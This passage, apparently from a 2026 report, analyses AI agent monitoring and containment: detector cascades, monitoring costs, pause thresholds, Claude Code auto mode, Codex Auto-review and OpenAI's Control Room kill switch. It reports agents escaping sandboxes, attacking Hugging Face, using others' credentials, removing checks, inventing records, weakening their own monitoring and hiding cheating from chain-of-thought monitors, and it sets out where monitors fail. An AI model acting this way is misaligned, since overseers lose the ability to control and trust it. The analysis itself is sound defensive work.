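People would receive about 13 alerts a day, more than half of them true. A single detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 170,000 to do as well, while no layer in this example has a rate below 1%. But the cascade misses 27% of harmful runs, even though each layer misses only 5 or 10%. As in any cascade, the false positive rates assumed for the later layers are optimistic, because the harmless runs that reach them look the most suspicious.

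### What the 20% pays for

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Inference is the computation a model does to produce its output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers and did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be 10% of its total inference compute.

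OpenAI doesn't break down the estimate in that post, but a rough calculation shows what matters most. Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens of files and tool results and writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands. Writing a token usually costs more than reading one, because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. If writing costs five times as much, the run costs 200,000 + 5 × 100,000 = 700,000 units.

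A reviewing model of the same size that reads the whole transcript once and writes a 2,000-token verdict uses 310,000 units, or 44% of what the run itself uses. If it checks after each of ten equal turns and rereads everything from the start each time, its use rises to 250%. Storing the results of earlier readings or reading only the latest part of the conversation would avoid much of that increase. A smaller model that uses a fifth as many units per token could do the single review for 9%.

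The probes cost almost nothing by comparison. If a full review costs C times as much as the run itself, a budget of 20% therefore covers a share of traffic of about

s = 0.20 / C

The random sample uses some of that budget. If the probes flag a share f of traffic, the reviewed share is s = f + 0.05(1 − f). The last column gives the highest f that the budget allows.

| Type of full review | Cost, compared with the run | Traffic that could receive it | Highest flag rate for the probes |
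|---|---|---|---|
| Same-size model, one reading | 44% | 45% | 42% |
| Review that costs as much as the run | 100% | 20% | 16% |
| Same-size model, ten readings from the start | 250% | 8% | 3% |

In the last row, the random sample uses about 60% of the budget, so frequent, thorough reviews leave little room for false alarms from the probes.

When the reviewing model reads everything, as it does for Codex, it has to cost much less than 20% of what the runs cost to leave money for investigations. The smaller model costs 9%, which leaves 11%. If an investigation costs five times as much as the run it examines, OpenAI could investigate about 2.2% of runs.

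A cheaper reviewer may also miss more cases. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the difference arose because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol, so the gap might shrink if it did the same for the other two.

### What the monitors have found

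OpenAI discloses its findings largely as individual cases. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help other researchers recognise the same behaviour, but they can't show how common it is, because OpenAI chose the cases rather than sampling them at random.

During a live OpenAI training run in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. It did so through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement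 learning on its most capable models while it strengthened the isolation.

This was a great improvement on July, when responders took five and a half hours after the decisive alert to begin stopping the evaluation. The intervals aren't quite comparable, because the September figures end when a person starts reading, not when the agent stops. The September case was also favourable, because the violation was easy to recognise and OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for training of the most capable models.

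OpenAI also counts flags across the steps of a training run to see whether a kind of misbehaviour is becoming more common. It uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, warns that changes in users and tasks complicate comparisons between models. For example, if Codex flags double in a month, the model may have become worse, the monitor may have improved, or employees may have started giving agents harder jobs.

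The company partly avoids this problem by having different models continue the same recorded conversations, which keeps the tasks constant. Another model simulates the tools' responses, so no agent can do real damage. However, the tested model may notice inconsistencies in these responses and behave differently because it suspects a test.

### How OpenAI tests the system

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It also audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitors. Each method can reveal a different kind of missed detection.

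A random sample of unflagged traffic can reveal misses by the probes that nobody thought to test for. It is useful mainly for estimating how many harmful runs the probes miss, because it catches few directly. If the probes catch 80% of harmful runs, sending 5% of unflagged runs to the reviewing model raises the share caught to only 81%. If reviewers find three harmful runs in that sample, the probes probably missed about 60 in all, though with only three cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175.

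This estimate counts only misbehaviour that the later layers detect. If a false excuse causes both the probes and the reviewing model to miss misbehaviour, the sample will appear clean. To measure these shared misses, people would have to read some transcripts that every layer had cleared.

Simulated attacks avoid that difficulty because the tester knows which runs are harmful. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. The agents change the task, watch the response and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect the same behaviour. These searches can't give a base rate of misbehaviour because the agents look for the worst cases.

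From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, which had also investigated the July attack, tried to defeat the version of the monitoring in use up to 21 July, before the expansion. According to their summary, as described by Diario TI, about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

In March, OpenAI had put the traffic outside its coverage at less than 0.1%. The two figures refer to different months and may count traffic differently, but the gap suggests that a company should measure coverage by checking which runs a monitor has read, because the traffic it is supposed to read can be a poor guide. If harmful runs were spread evenly and the monitor caught 90% of those it read, the unread 10% would reduce overall recall to 81%.

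OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses that the testers found and is still working on one. METR and Redwood did not assess the fixes, and OpenAI could remove from their summary any information it considered confidential.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI also fed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident to its new monitors. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this warning would have given responders enough time to intervene.

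These intervals are hard to reconcile with the timeline in OpenAI's August report, in which agents regained internet access about three days before the attack. The replay may have started from a later escape. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

The replay is good evidence that the new system would have covered the biggest gap. In July the evaluation had no monitor for misaligned behaviour at all, and even a mediocre one might have noticed agents openly discussing their escape. But it says much less about recall on new incidents. If a monitor catches all of n independent incidents, the tester can be 95% confident only that its recall is at least

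0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor catches the only incident it is tested on, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 5%. If it caught all of 20 different incidents, the bound would be 86%. The September case adds little evidence, because people would probably not have heard of it if the monitor had missed it.

The formula also assumes that OpenAI built the monitor without looking at the incident used to test it. OpenAI redesigned its monitoring in response to this attack, so its engineers knew which behaviour to look for. They may have chosen instructions and thresholds that suit this attack, even if they didn't tune the system on the recording. A fairer test would use incidents the engineers hadn't seen.

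The size of the attack also made it easier to detect. With about 700 agents taking part, a monitor that had only a 0.5% chance of catching each one would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one, if its errors were independent. It would catch a single agent only once in 200 attempts. The early alert in the replay suggests that the monitor tested is much better than this, since fewer agents had probably escaped after 30 minutes, but a test on one or two agents would be more informative.

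Newer models may also be harder to monitor. The agents in July described their deceptions openly in their chains of thought. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors can for now catch particular sabotage and escape attempts if they see both the reasoning and the actions. A monitor that relies on agents describing their deceptions could therefore pass the replay and fail on a newer model that does the same things without describing them.

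A successful replay doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor raises. A monitor that sent an alert about every cybersecurity evaluation would also have passed the replay. OpenAI could also replay a few hundred ordinary evaluations and count the alerts to find out whether responders would take the alert seriously. Responders received a true alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue, so an earlier warning would not necessarily have stopped the attack.

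The 30-hour margin in the replay also depends on somebody being available to respond. OpenAI currently pages staff about evaluations only during working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is more than twice that margin. The work would continue in the meantime unless the system paused it automatically.

### Monitoring without teaching models to hide

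OpenAI's monitors might become less useful if it used them to punish misbehaviour in training. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 by cheating and an average of 0.6 by working honestly. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 80% of the cheating described openly there, and each caught attempt earns nothing. Open cheating then earns 0.2 on average, so training discourages it. But cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention still earns 1, so training favours this most.

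OpenAI observed this effect in earlier experiments, in which agents continued to cheat but hid it in their reasoning. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data. Hidden and open cheating then both earn a reward of 1, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

However, cheating still earns more reward than honest work. OpenAI had already concluded that training reinforced the agents' use of improvised message channels before the Hugging Face attack. It therefore has to either remove the opportunity to cheat or improve the system that assigns rewards. It says it is working on reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour, but these could create the same incentive to hide if they score the reasoning as well as the result.

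The monitors also work asynchronously, so training continues while they examine earlier activity. Waiting for every investigation would slow down the training of a model on thousands of tasks at once. But an agent can keep acting before anyone has finished checking what it did, so isolation and limited permissions have to contain any harm in the meantime.

OpenAI believes that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chains of thought reveal. If so, leaving rewards unchanged may slow the loss of useful reasoning but can't guarantee that the reasoning stays readable. The network logs in layer 3 should then become more important.

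### Enforcing coverage from outside

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its coding agents had weakened monitoring on workloads they changed or launched. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. OpenAI plans to test whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid monitoring.

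OpenAI requires an automated reviewer for internal Codex use and has updated it to block attempts to disable monitoring. This is useful, but it depends on the reviewer correctly identifying what an agent is trying to do. Like any detector, it will miss some attempts, and each miss could leave a whole workload unmonitored.

The stronger remedy is to enforce monitoring coverage from outside the workload, where the agent has no control. Under OpenAI's plans, each type of workload will need a safety case for its monitoring, and software will shut down any workload that lacks one. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

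Such a check compares the list of running workloads, which the system that assigns computing power already has, with the monitoring service's list of workloads it has recently read. Any workload that appears only on the first list lacks a monitor. The check doesn't need to judge an agent's intentions, so it finds a programmer's mistake as easily as an agent's sabotage. Unmonitored workloads also have a much higher base rate than malicious behaviour, because configuration errors are common.

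A workload that appears on both lists might still send incomplete records or have alerts that reach nobody. The company can test for such faults by occasionally planting a harmless event in a workload and checking that the expected alert arrives. If one planted event in 50 raises no alert, the company can look for the fault before a real incident occurs. This test works only if agents can't tell planted events from real ones and can't influence the check.

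Customers' use is harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI runs a version of the system when external users use tools with models that exceed its critical threshold for cyber capability. Diario TI reports that this version covers one of OpenAI's developer interfaces but not another, and that commitments not to retain some customers' data can limit the context available to the monitors. The system can pause a conversation for the user to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, which then have to deal with the false alarms. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review flagged cases, so the company may not learn which alerts were true.

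### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 give more detail on how flagged transcripts reach human reviewers than the accounts of OpenAI's new system do. Anthropic's offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and automated review passes about 50 of them to people. If one in 1,000 of the transcripts it discards deserved attention, the automated review would miss about 100 a week, twice as many as people read.

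OpenAI's March monitor raised about 46 moderate alerts a week, so two companies with different agents, traffic and definitions both ended up with about 50 cases a week. This could be a coincidence, but the number probably depends more on how many cases a small team can investigate than on how often agents misbehave. If so, the similar counts don't show that the two companies' agents are equally safe.

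Anthropic checks actions on its main internal platform before they happen, while OpenAI mostly monitors activity after it happens.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents during cybersecurity tests that they barely monitored. OpenAI's involved ExploitGym, and Anthropic's occurred in traffic of which it reviewed only 0.2%. In both cases, better monitoring coverage would have helped more than a more accurate detector.

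In August, OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic argued that it didn't need to slow down as long as its safeguards held. According to The Next Web, Anthropic supported this position with a 186-page risk report. Whether the position was reasonable depends largely on how many harmful runs Anthropic's monitors miss, which can't be determined from alert counts.

Google DeepMind's study of its Gemini probes reports miss rates and false positive rates, so outsiders can calculate precision at any base rate. But these rates come from tests on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They don't describe how the company monitors its own agents, and they may not carry over to agents that misbehave without being asked.

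Outside assessors could provide the missing error rates. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise.

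A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. It will assess four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

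## Automatic blocking, pausing and containment in 2026

An alert limits harm only if a person or a program acts on it in time. Software can respond within seconds, even when no staff are on duty, but it also acts on false alarms. The damage from a mistaken stop depends on how much work it interrupts and how easily staff can undo it.

### The range of responses

The table lists the main responses from the least to the most disruptive.

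| Response | What it interrupts | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Deny one action | One command; the agent can try another way | Approve the command and let the agent retry |
| Ask the user | The run, until the user answers | The user approves the action |
| Pause a run | One agent's task | Resume the run from its saved state |
| Revoke credentials | Every agent, program and person using them | Issue new credentials and install them everywhere |
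| Stop a class of workloads | All cybersecurity evaluations, for example | Check and restart each workload |
| Halt a model everywhere | Everyone and everything that depends on the model | Switch the model back on and repair the interrupted work |

Some of these measures interrupt more work than they seem to. A coding agent often uses its developer's credentials, so revoking them locks the developer out too. Asking the user a question can delay an overnight run for hours if the user is asleep.

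OpenAI has stopped whole classes of workloads twice. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which workloads could restart, and many involving GPT-6 Astra were still paused in mid-August. The second pause, in September, ended on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

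OpenAI says it has tools to quickly shut down deployments of models that customers use, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*.

### When to stop a run without review

Suppose a detector marks a run and nobody is available to read the alert. Let p be the probability that the run is harmful and S the cost of a false stop, including the lost work. As in the formula for reading alerts, aL is the loss that a response averts. Stopping the run saves aL with probability p and wastes S with probability 1 − p, so it is worth doing when p × aL is greater than (1 − p) × S. This gives

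p > S/(S + aL)

If a false stop costs $2,000 and stopping a harmful run averts $30,000 in losses, stopping a run is worthwhile once the probability that it is harmful reaches 2,000/32,000, or 6.25%. That is 125 times the 0.05% at which an alert was worth reading. In the earlier example of a million runs a day, the average alert reaches 6.25% only if the detector's false positive rate is 0.01% or lower. At rates of 0.1% or 1%, the alerts are worth reading, but software shouldn't stop runs based on them.

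### When to pause during review

A pause lasts only as long as the review. Let s be the cost of each minute that harmless work stands idle, and d the damage a harmful run would do each minute. During a review of T minutes, a pause prevents dT of damage if the run is harmful and wastes sT if it isn't. T cancels, and pausing is worthwhile when

p > s/(s + d)

If idle work costs $10 a minute and a harmful run does $500 of damage a minute, the threshold is 10/510, or about 2%.

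This is lower than 6.25% because staff can undo a pause. With a ten-minute review, a false pause costs $100 instead of $2,000, a twentieth as much. The pause prevents only ten minutes of damage, so the benefit also falls, but only to a sixth, from $30,000 to $5,000. If idle time were expensive enough, a pause could need a higher threshold than a permanent stop.

Restarting a run also costs something. Logins may have expired, or the agent may have lost the work since its last save. If a restart costs R, the threshold becomes

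p > (sT + R)/(sT + R + dT)

A restart cost of $200 raises the threshold to 5.7% for a ten-minute review and 2.6% for an hour-long one. For a two-minute review it is 18%, because a short pause prevents little damage but still adds the full restart cost. Letting the run continue is often better if a reviewer can answer within two minutes.

The formulas assume that damage builds up steadily, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, before any alert, and a pause then comes too late. Theft can take longer. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, nearly three a minute, between the decisive alert and the start of containment. Pausing the agents when the alert came could have prevented most of the theft.

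When a reviewer is available, a permanent stop is rarely the best choice, though this depends on the reviewer's accuracy. With the ten-minute review at $15 and the restart at $200, if the reviewer never makes a mistake, stopping the run permanently without review is cheaper only when the alert is more than 99% likely to be true. If the reviewer misses 17% of true alerts, as the analysts without AI did in Bono's trial, that threshold falls to about 25%, because each miss lets a harmful run resume.

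### Auto mode in Claude Code

Of the automatic responses, denying a single action interrupts the least work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

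Because most requests are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the software replaced an ordinary command with a clearly dangerous one that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

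The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a fall of more than two-thirds within a session suggests that frequent questions weaken review.

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of these questions with an automatic check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without the check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the rest, including most system commands and web requests, before they run.

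The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second runs only if the first blocks, and examines the same action with written reasoning. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action. In tests, adding the explanations and the tools' results made the classifier less accurate.

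Anthropic tested the cascade on ordinary tool calls by employees, on real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and on artificial attempts to steal data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

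The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also lets through about 11% of the real cases that reach it. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

The classifier did far better than the testers on the commands shown in the experiment, blocking 937 of 1,053 (89%). Adding the testers' decisions would have blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. That is 5%, well below the testers' average refusal rate of 13.6%, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

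Evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends careful manual review for important production systems, so people doing riskier work may be more likely to choose manual approval.

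### What follows a denial

When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends.

This makes a false denial cheap. Suppose each one costs $1 in computing and delay. With $30,000 at stake, an action is worth denying if it has more than about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being harmful. If a classifier has a 0.4% false positive rate and 83% recall, the actions it flags meet that threshold even when only one action in 6 million is harmful. If the system instead ended the whole run, at $2,000 per false stop, about one action in 3,100 would have to be harmful to justify it.

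Repeated false denials can still end a harmless run. At a false-denial rate of 0.4%, three in a row would be extremely unlikely if errors were independent, but an agent often retries something similar after a denial. If each retry has a 50% chance of another false denial, about one checked action in 1,000 begins a series of three. A run with 200 checked actions would then have about an 18% chance of stopping for the user.

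At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but doesn't say how many denials were correct. If sessions averaged 26 checked actions, a false positive rate of 0.4% would be enough to produce the same figure.

An outside test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave much worse results on 253 actions in 128 constructed scenarios. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Even among actions of the kind the classifier checks, it missed 70%. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human verification, and this test and Anthropic's may define unauthorised actions differently. The contrast still shows that neither 17% nor 81% is a general miss rate.

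Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In Apollo Research's tests with artificial attacks, it missed 12% before the changes and 7% after them. Anthropic gives no new false positive rate, so it is unclear how the changes affected false denials. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code on 14 August.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and needs approval for actions outside it, such as many network requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve these actions. The second agent, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, has no task to finish, so it has less reason to treat a restriction as an obstacle.

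The researchers illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer method in four cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, it would have interrupted users 720 times. Overall, the researchers estimate that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often.

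In a larger sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. The 0.9% it denied is only a rough estimate of its false positive rate, because users approve nearly everything, so some of those denials may have been correct. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include actions that skip the classifier.

Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far in pursuing the user's goal, but Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases. They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that detecting a model that hides its intentions requires other monitoring.

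According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an agent whose action is denied receives the reason and must find a safer method or ask the user, as in Claude Code. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end its current turn. The second limit suits long runs better than Anthropic's limit of 20 denials in total. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless agent would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 checked actions, even if the denials were spread evenly. To reach OpenAI's second limit, it would need a denial rate of 20% over its last 50 reviews.

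After a false denial, a user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewing agent checks it again and can still refuse. When harmless actions constantly need review, OpenAI advises widening the sandbox slightly instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. This reduces the number of alerts generated, as rewriting a bad detection rule does.

The evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack ran without Auto-review. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run tested.

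### The 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for incidents that checks on individual actions may not prevent. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, it raises a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek calls the pause a requirement, but OpenAI's wording leaves a little more room for judgement.

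The new rule allows suspicious activity to continue only if somebody can prove that the alert was false, so a plausible explanation is no longer enough. On 27 June, on-call staff could let a suspicious evaluation continue without that proof.

If 10 of 100 severe alerts are true and staff pause all 100 activities immediately, only 10% of the pauses are right. If staff first spend up to half an hour reviewing the alerts and clear 60 of the 90 false ones, they pause 40 activities, and 25% of those pauses are right. But harmful activity can continue during the review, and at $500 a minute, a 30-minute delay costs $15,000 for each true alert.

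If idle work costs $10 a minute, waiting to pause would make no sense, because a 10% chance of harm is already well above the 2% threshold for a pause. But a large training run that occupies 10,000 processors at $3 an hour each costs $500 a minute when idle. Pausing it at a 25% chance of harm makes sense only if the possible damage is at least three times as high, or $1,500 a minute. The rule therefore implies that OpenAI considers a breach much more expensive than idle processors.

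Only the most severe alerts trigger the rule. In its August report, OpenAI said it was still developing the severity levels and the response for each. Its examples of behaviour that might require escalation include attempts to get around a restriction, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attacks on another organisation's security controls. OpenAI also plans to decide in advance who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

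OpenAI promised in its report to page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, but in late October staff still covered evaluations only during working hours, so a nighttime alert about an evaluation might not reach anyone or start the 30 minutes.

After an agent got around internet restrictions through DNS in September, OpenAI found similar cases to which its monitors had given too low a severity level, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In the September case, a person was reviewing the alert within minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run failed to stop automatically as expected, and that staff were unsure whether it should have stopped.

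### Stopping a job from outside

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that stops research jobs without relying on the job's own software. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, every job has an identification number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks that number with Control Room. If somebody has stopped the job, the model produces nothing more for it. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests.

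Monitors can trigger a stop automatically, depending on the severity of what they find. NDTV Profit reported in October that some critical alerts pause the affected workload while the investigation continues. The 30-minute wait does not apply in these cases.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model. If an agent has already launched a program or copied a password, responders still have to end the program and replace the password.

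Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often these systems stop harmless work. CIOL notes that the company hasn't said how many jobs Control Room has ended or how many false alerts have led to interventions. OpenAI hasn't published such figures for the monitor that pauses long runs either.

A false stop can be harder for OpenAI's customers to undo than for its own staff. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, written for developers who build on its models, says that monitoring can stop a conversation by mistake and that there is no general way to resume it. These customers therefore face S, the loss of the interrupted work, even though OpenAI's alert describes the request as "paused". The document also warns that the stop doesn't reverse earlier actions and that the alert doesn't confirm that execution has ended.

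### Automatic containment in companies

Companies that use agents face the same choice but have less information about the agents. Salesforce plans to end the most extreme agent sessions automatically, but only after staging attacks in a controlled environment. Staged attacks can show how many harmful sessions the system would stop and how quickly, but not how many harmless sessions it would stop in real use.

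Salesforce could measure that by logging the sessions its software would have ended and having people judge them. If 10 of the first 50 were harmful, the company could be fairly confident that at least 10% of such stops would be correct, which is above the 6.25% threshold in the example. At 30 alerts a day, it would collect 50 in less than two days. The threshold would be higher if ending a session interrupted an important customer's work.

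Some security products already respond to attacks without waiting for an analyst. Microsoft Defender can disable a user's account or isolate a computer when it detects an attack in progress, and analysts can reverse the action later. Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have also developed kill switches for AI systems, according to The Indian Express.

These responses become less useful if many agents share one account. If 50 agents share an account and disabling it wastes $2,000 of work per agent, a false stop costs $100,000, and the threshold rises from 6.25% to 77%. If each agent has its own account, the company can cut off one without stopping the other 49. Before the July incident, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the Artifactory server. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads after the agents had taken control of the server.

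### Speed and the risk of a mass stop

The main argument for automatic containment is that agents can do damage faster than people can respond. At $500 of damage a minute, an automatic stop after 35 seconds allows about $290, a response at the 30-minute limit allows $15,000, and one as slow as September's allows $75,000. Some harm happens even faster, as in a case at Anthropic where Claude tried to end processes on about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands before they ran, whereas an alert to a person would probably have come too late.

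The argument against automated response is that one faulty rule can stop a whole fleet, just as updates from McAfee and Microsoft disabled files on many computers at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 30,000 agents whose idle time costs $10 a minute each, wrongly pausing 100 agents a day for half an hour would cost the company about $11 million a year. One faulty rule that paused all of them for an hour would cost $18 million.

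Control Room carries a similar risk by design. The Insider reports that if Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, models stop answering requests until it recovers. This already applied to research on the most capable models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. Stopping the models keeps an agent from escaping control by disabling Control Room, but it also means that one breakdown can halt the company's research.

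Attackers can also trigger stops. If a detector pauses an agent when it finds suspicious text, anyone who can send the agent a document may be able to interrupt its work. A flood of alerts is especially disruptive under OpenAI's rule. If ten alerts arrive together and three responders each need 20 minutes to clear one, the team can clear only three within half an hour and has to pause the other seven activities, even if every alert is false.

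One safeguard is a mild response where outsiders can easily cause a false alarm. When auto mode's detector finds suspicious instructions in a web page or file, Anthropic adds a warning for the agent instead of ending the session, so an attacker who plants such text may distract the agent but doesn't stop it.

A company can also limit the number of automatic stops per hour. If a fleet normally has ten false stops an hour and they are independent, chance alone would practically never produce more than 30, so a limit of 30 would rarely interfere with ordinary containment. If the software reaches the limit, either a rule is faulty or many agents are misbehaving together, as about 700 did in July. In the second case, it would be dangerous to let agents that haven't been stopped continue unchecked, so the software could cut their internet access, which still allows local work, and page someone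 to decide about a full stop.

Staged release reduces the damage from a bad rule. In a fleet with 100,000 runs a day, a rule that wrongly stops 5% of them would cause 5,000 false stops on its first day, but only about 50 if the company first applied it to 1% of runs. If that first day had a thousand harmless runs and no false stops, it would show only that the false-stop rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 300 false stops a day across the fleet. The company should therefore extend the rule in several steps.

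Staff also need to test whether stopped work can resume. If one paused run in ten fails to restart and loses $2,000 of work, the average restart cost is $200 per pause, the amount that raised the threshold for a ten-minute pause from 2% to 5.7% in the earlier example. Regularly pausing and resuming a few harmless runs would reveal such failures before they become expensive.

The repair must not depend on anything the stop disables, such as the network connection in McAfee's case. A company that halts a model everywhere may likewise disable the monitors and triage agents that run on it. It would then need another model, or enough trained people, to investigate the alert and restart the work.
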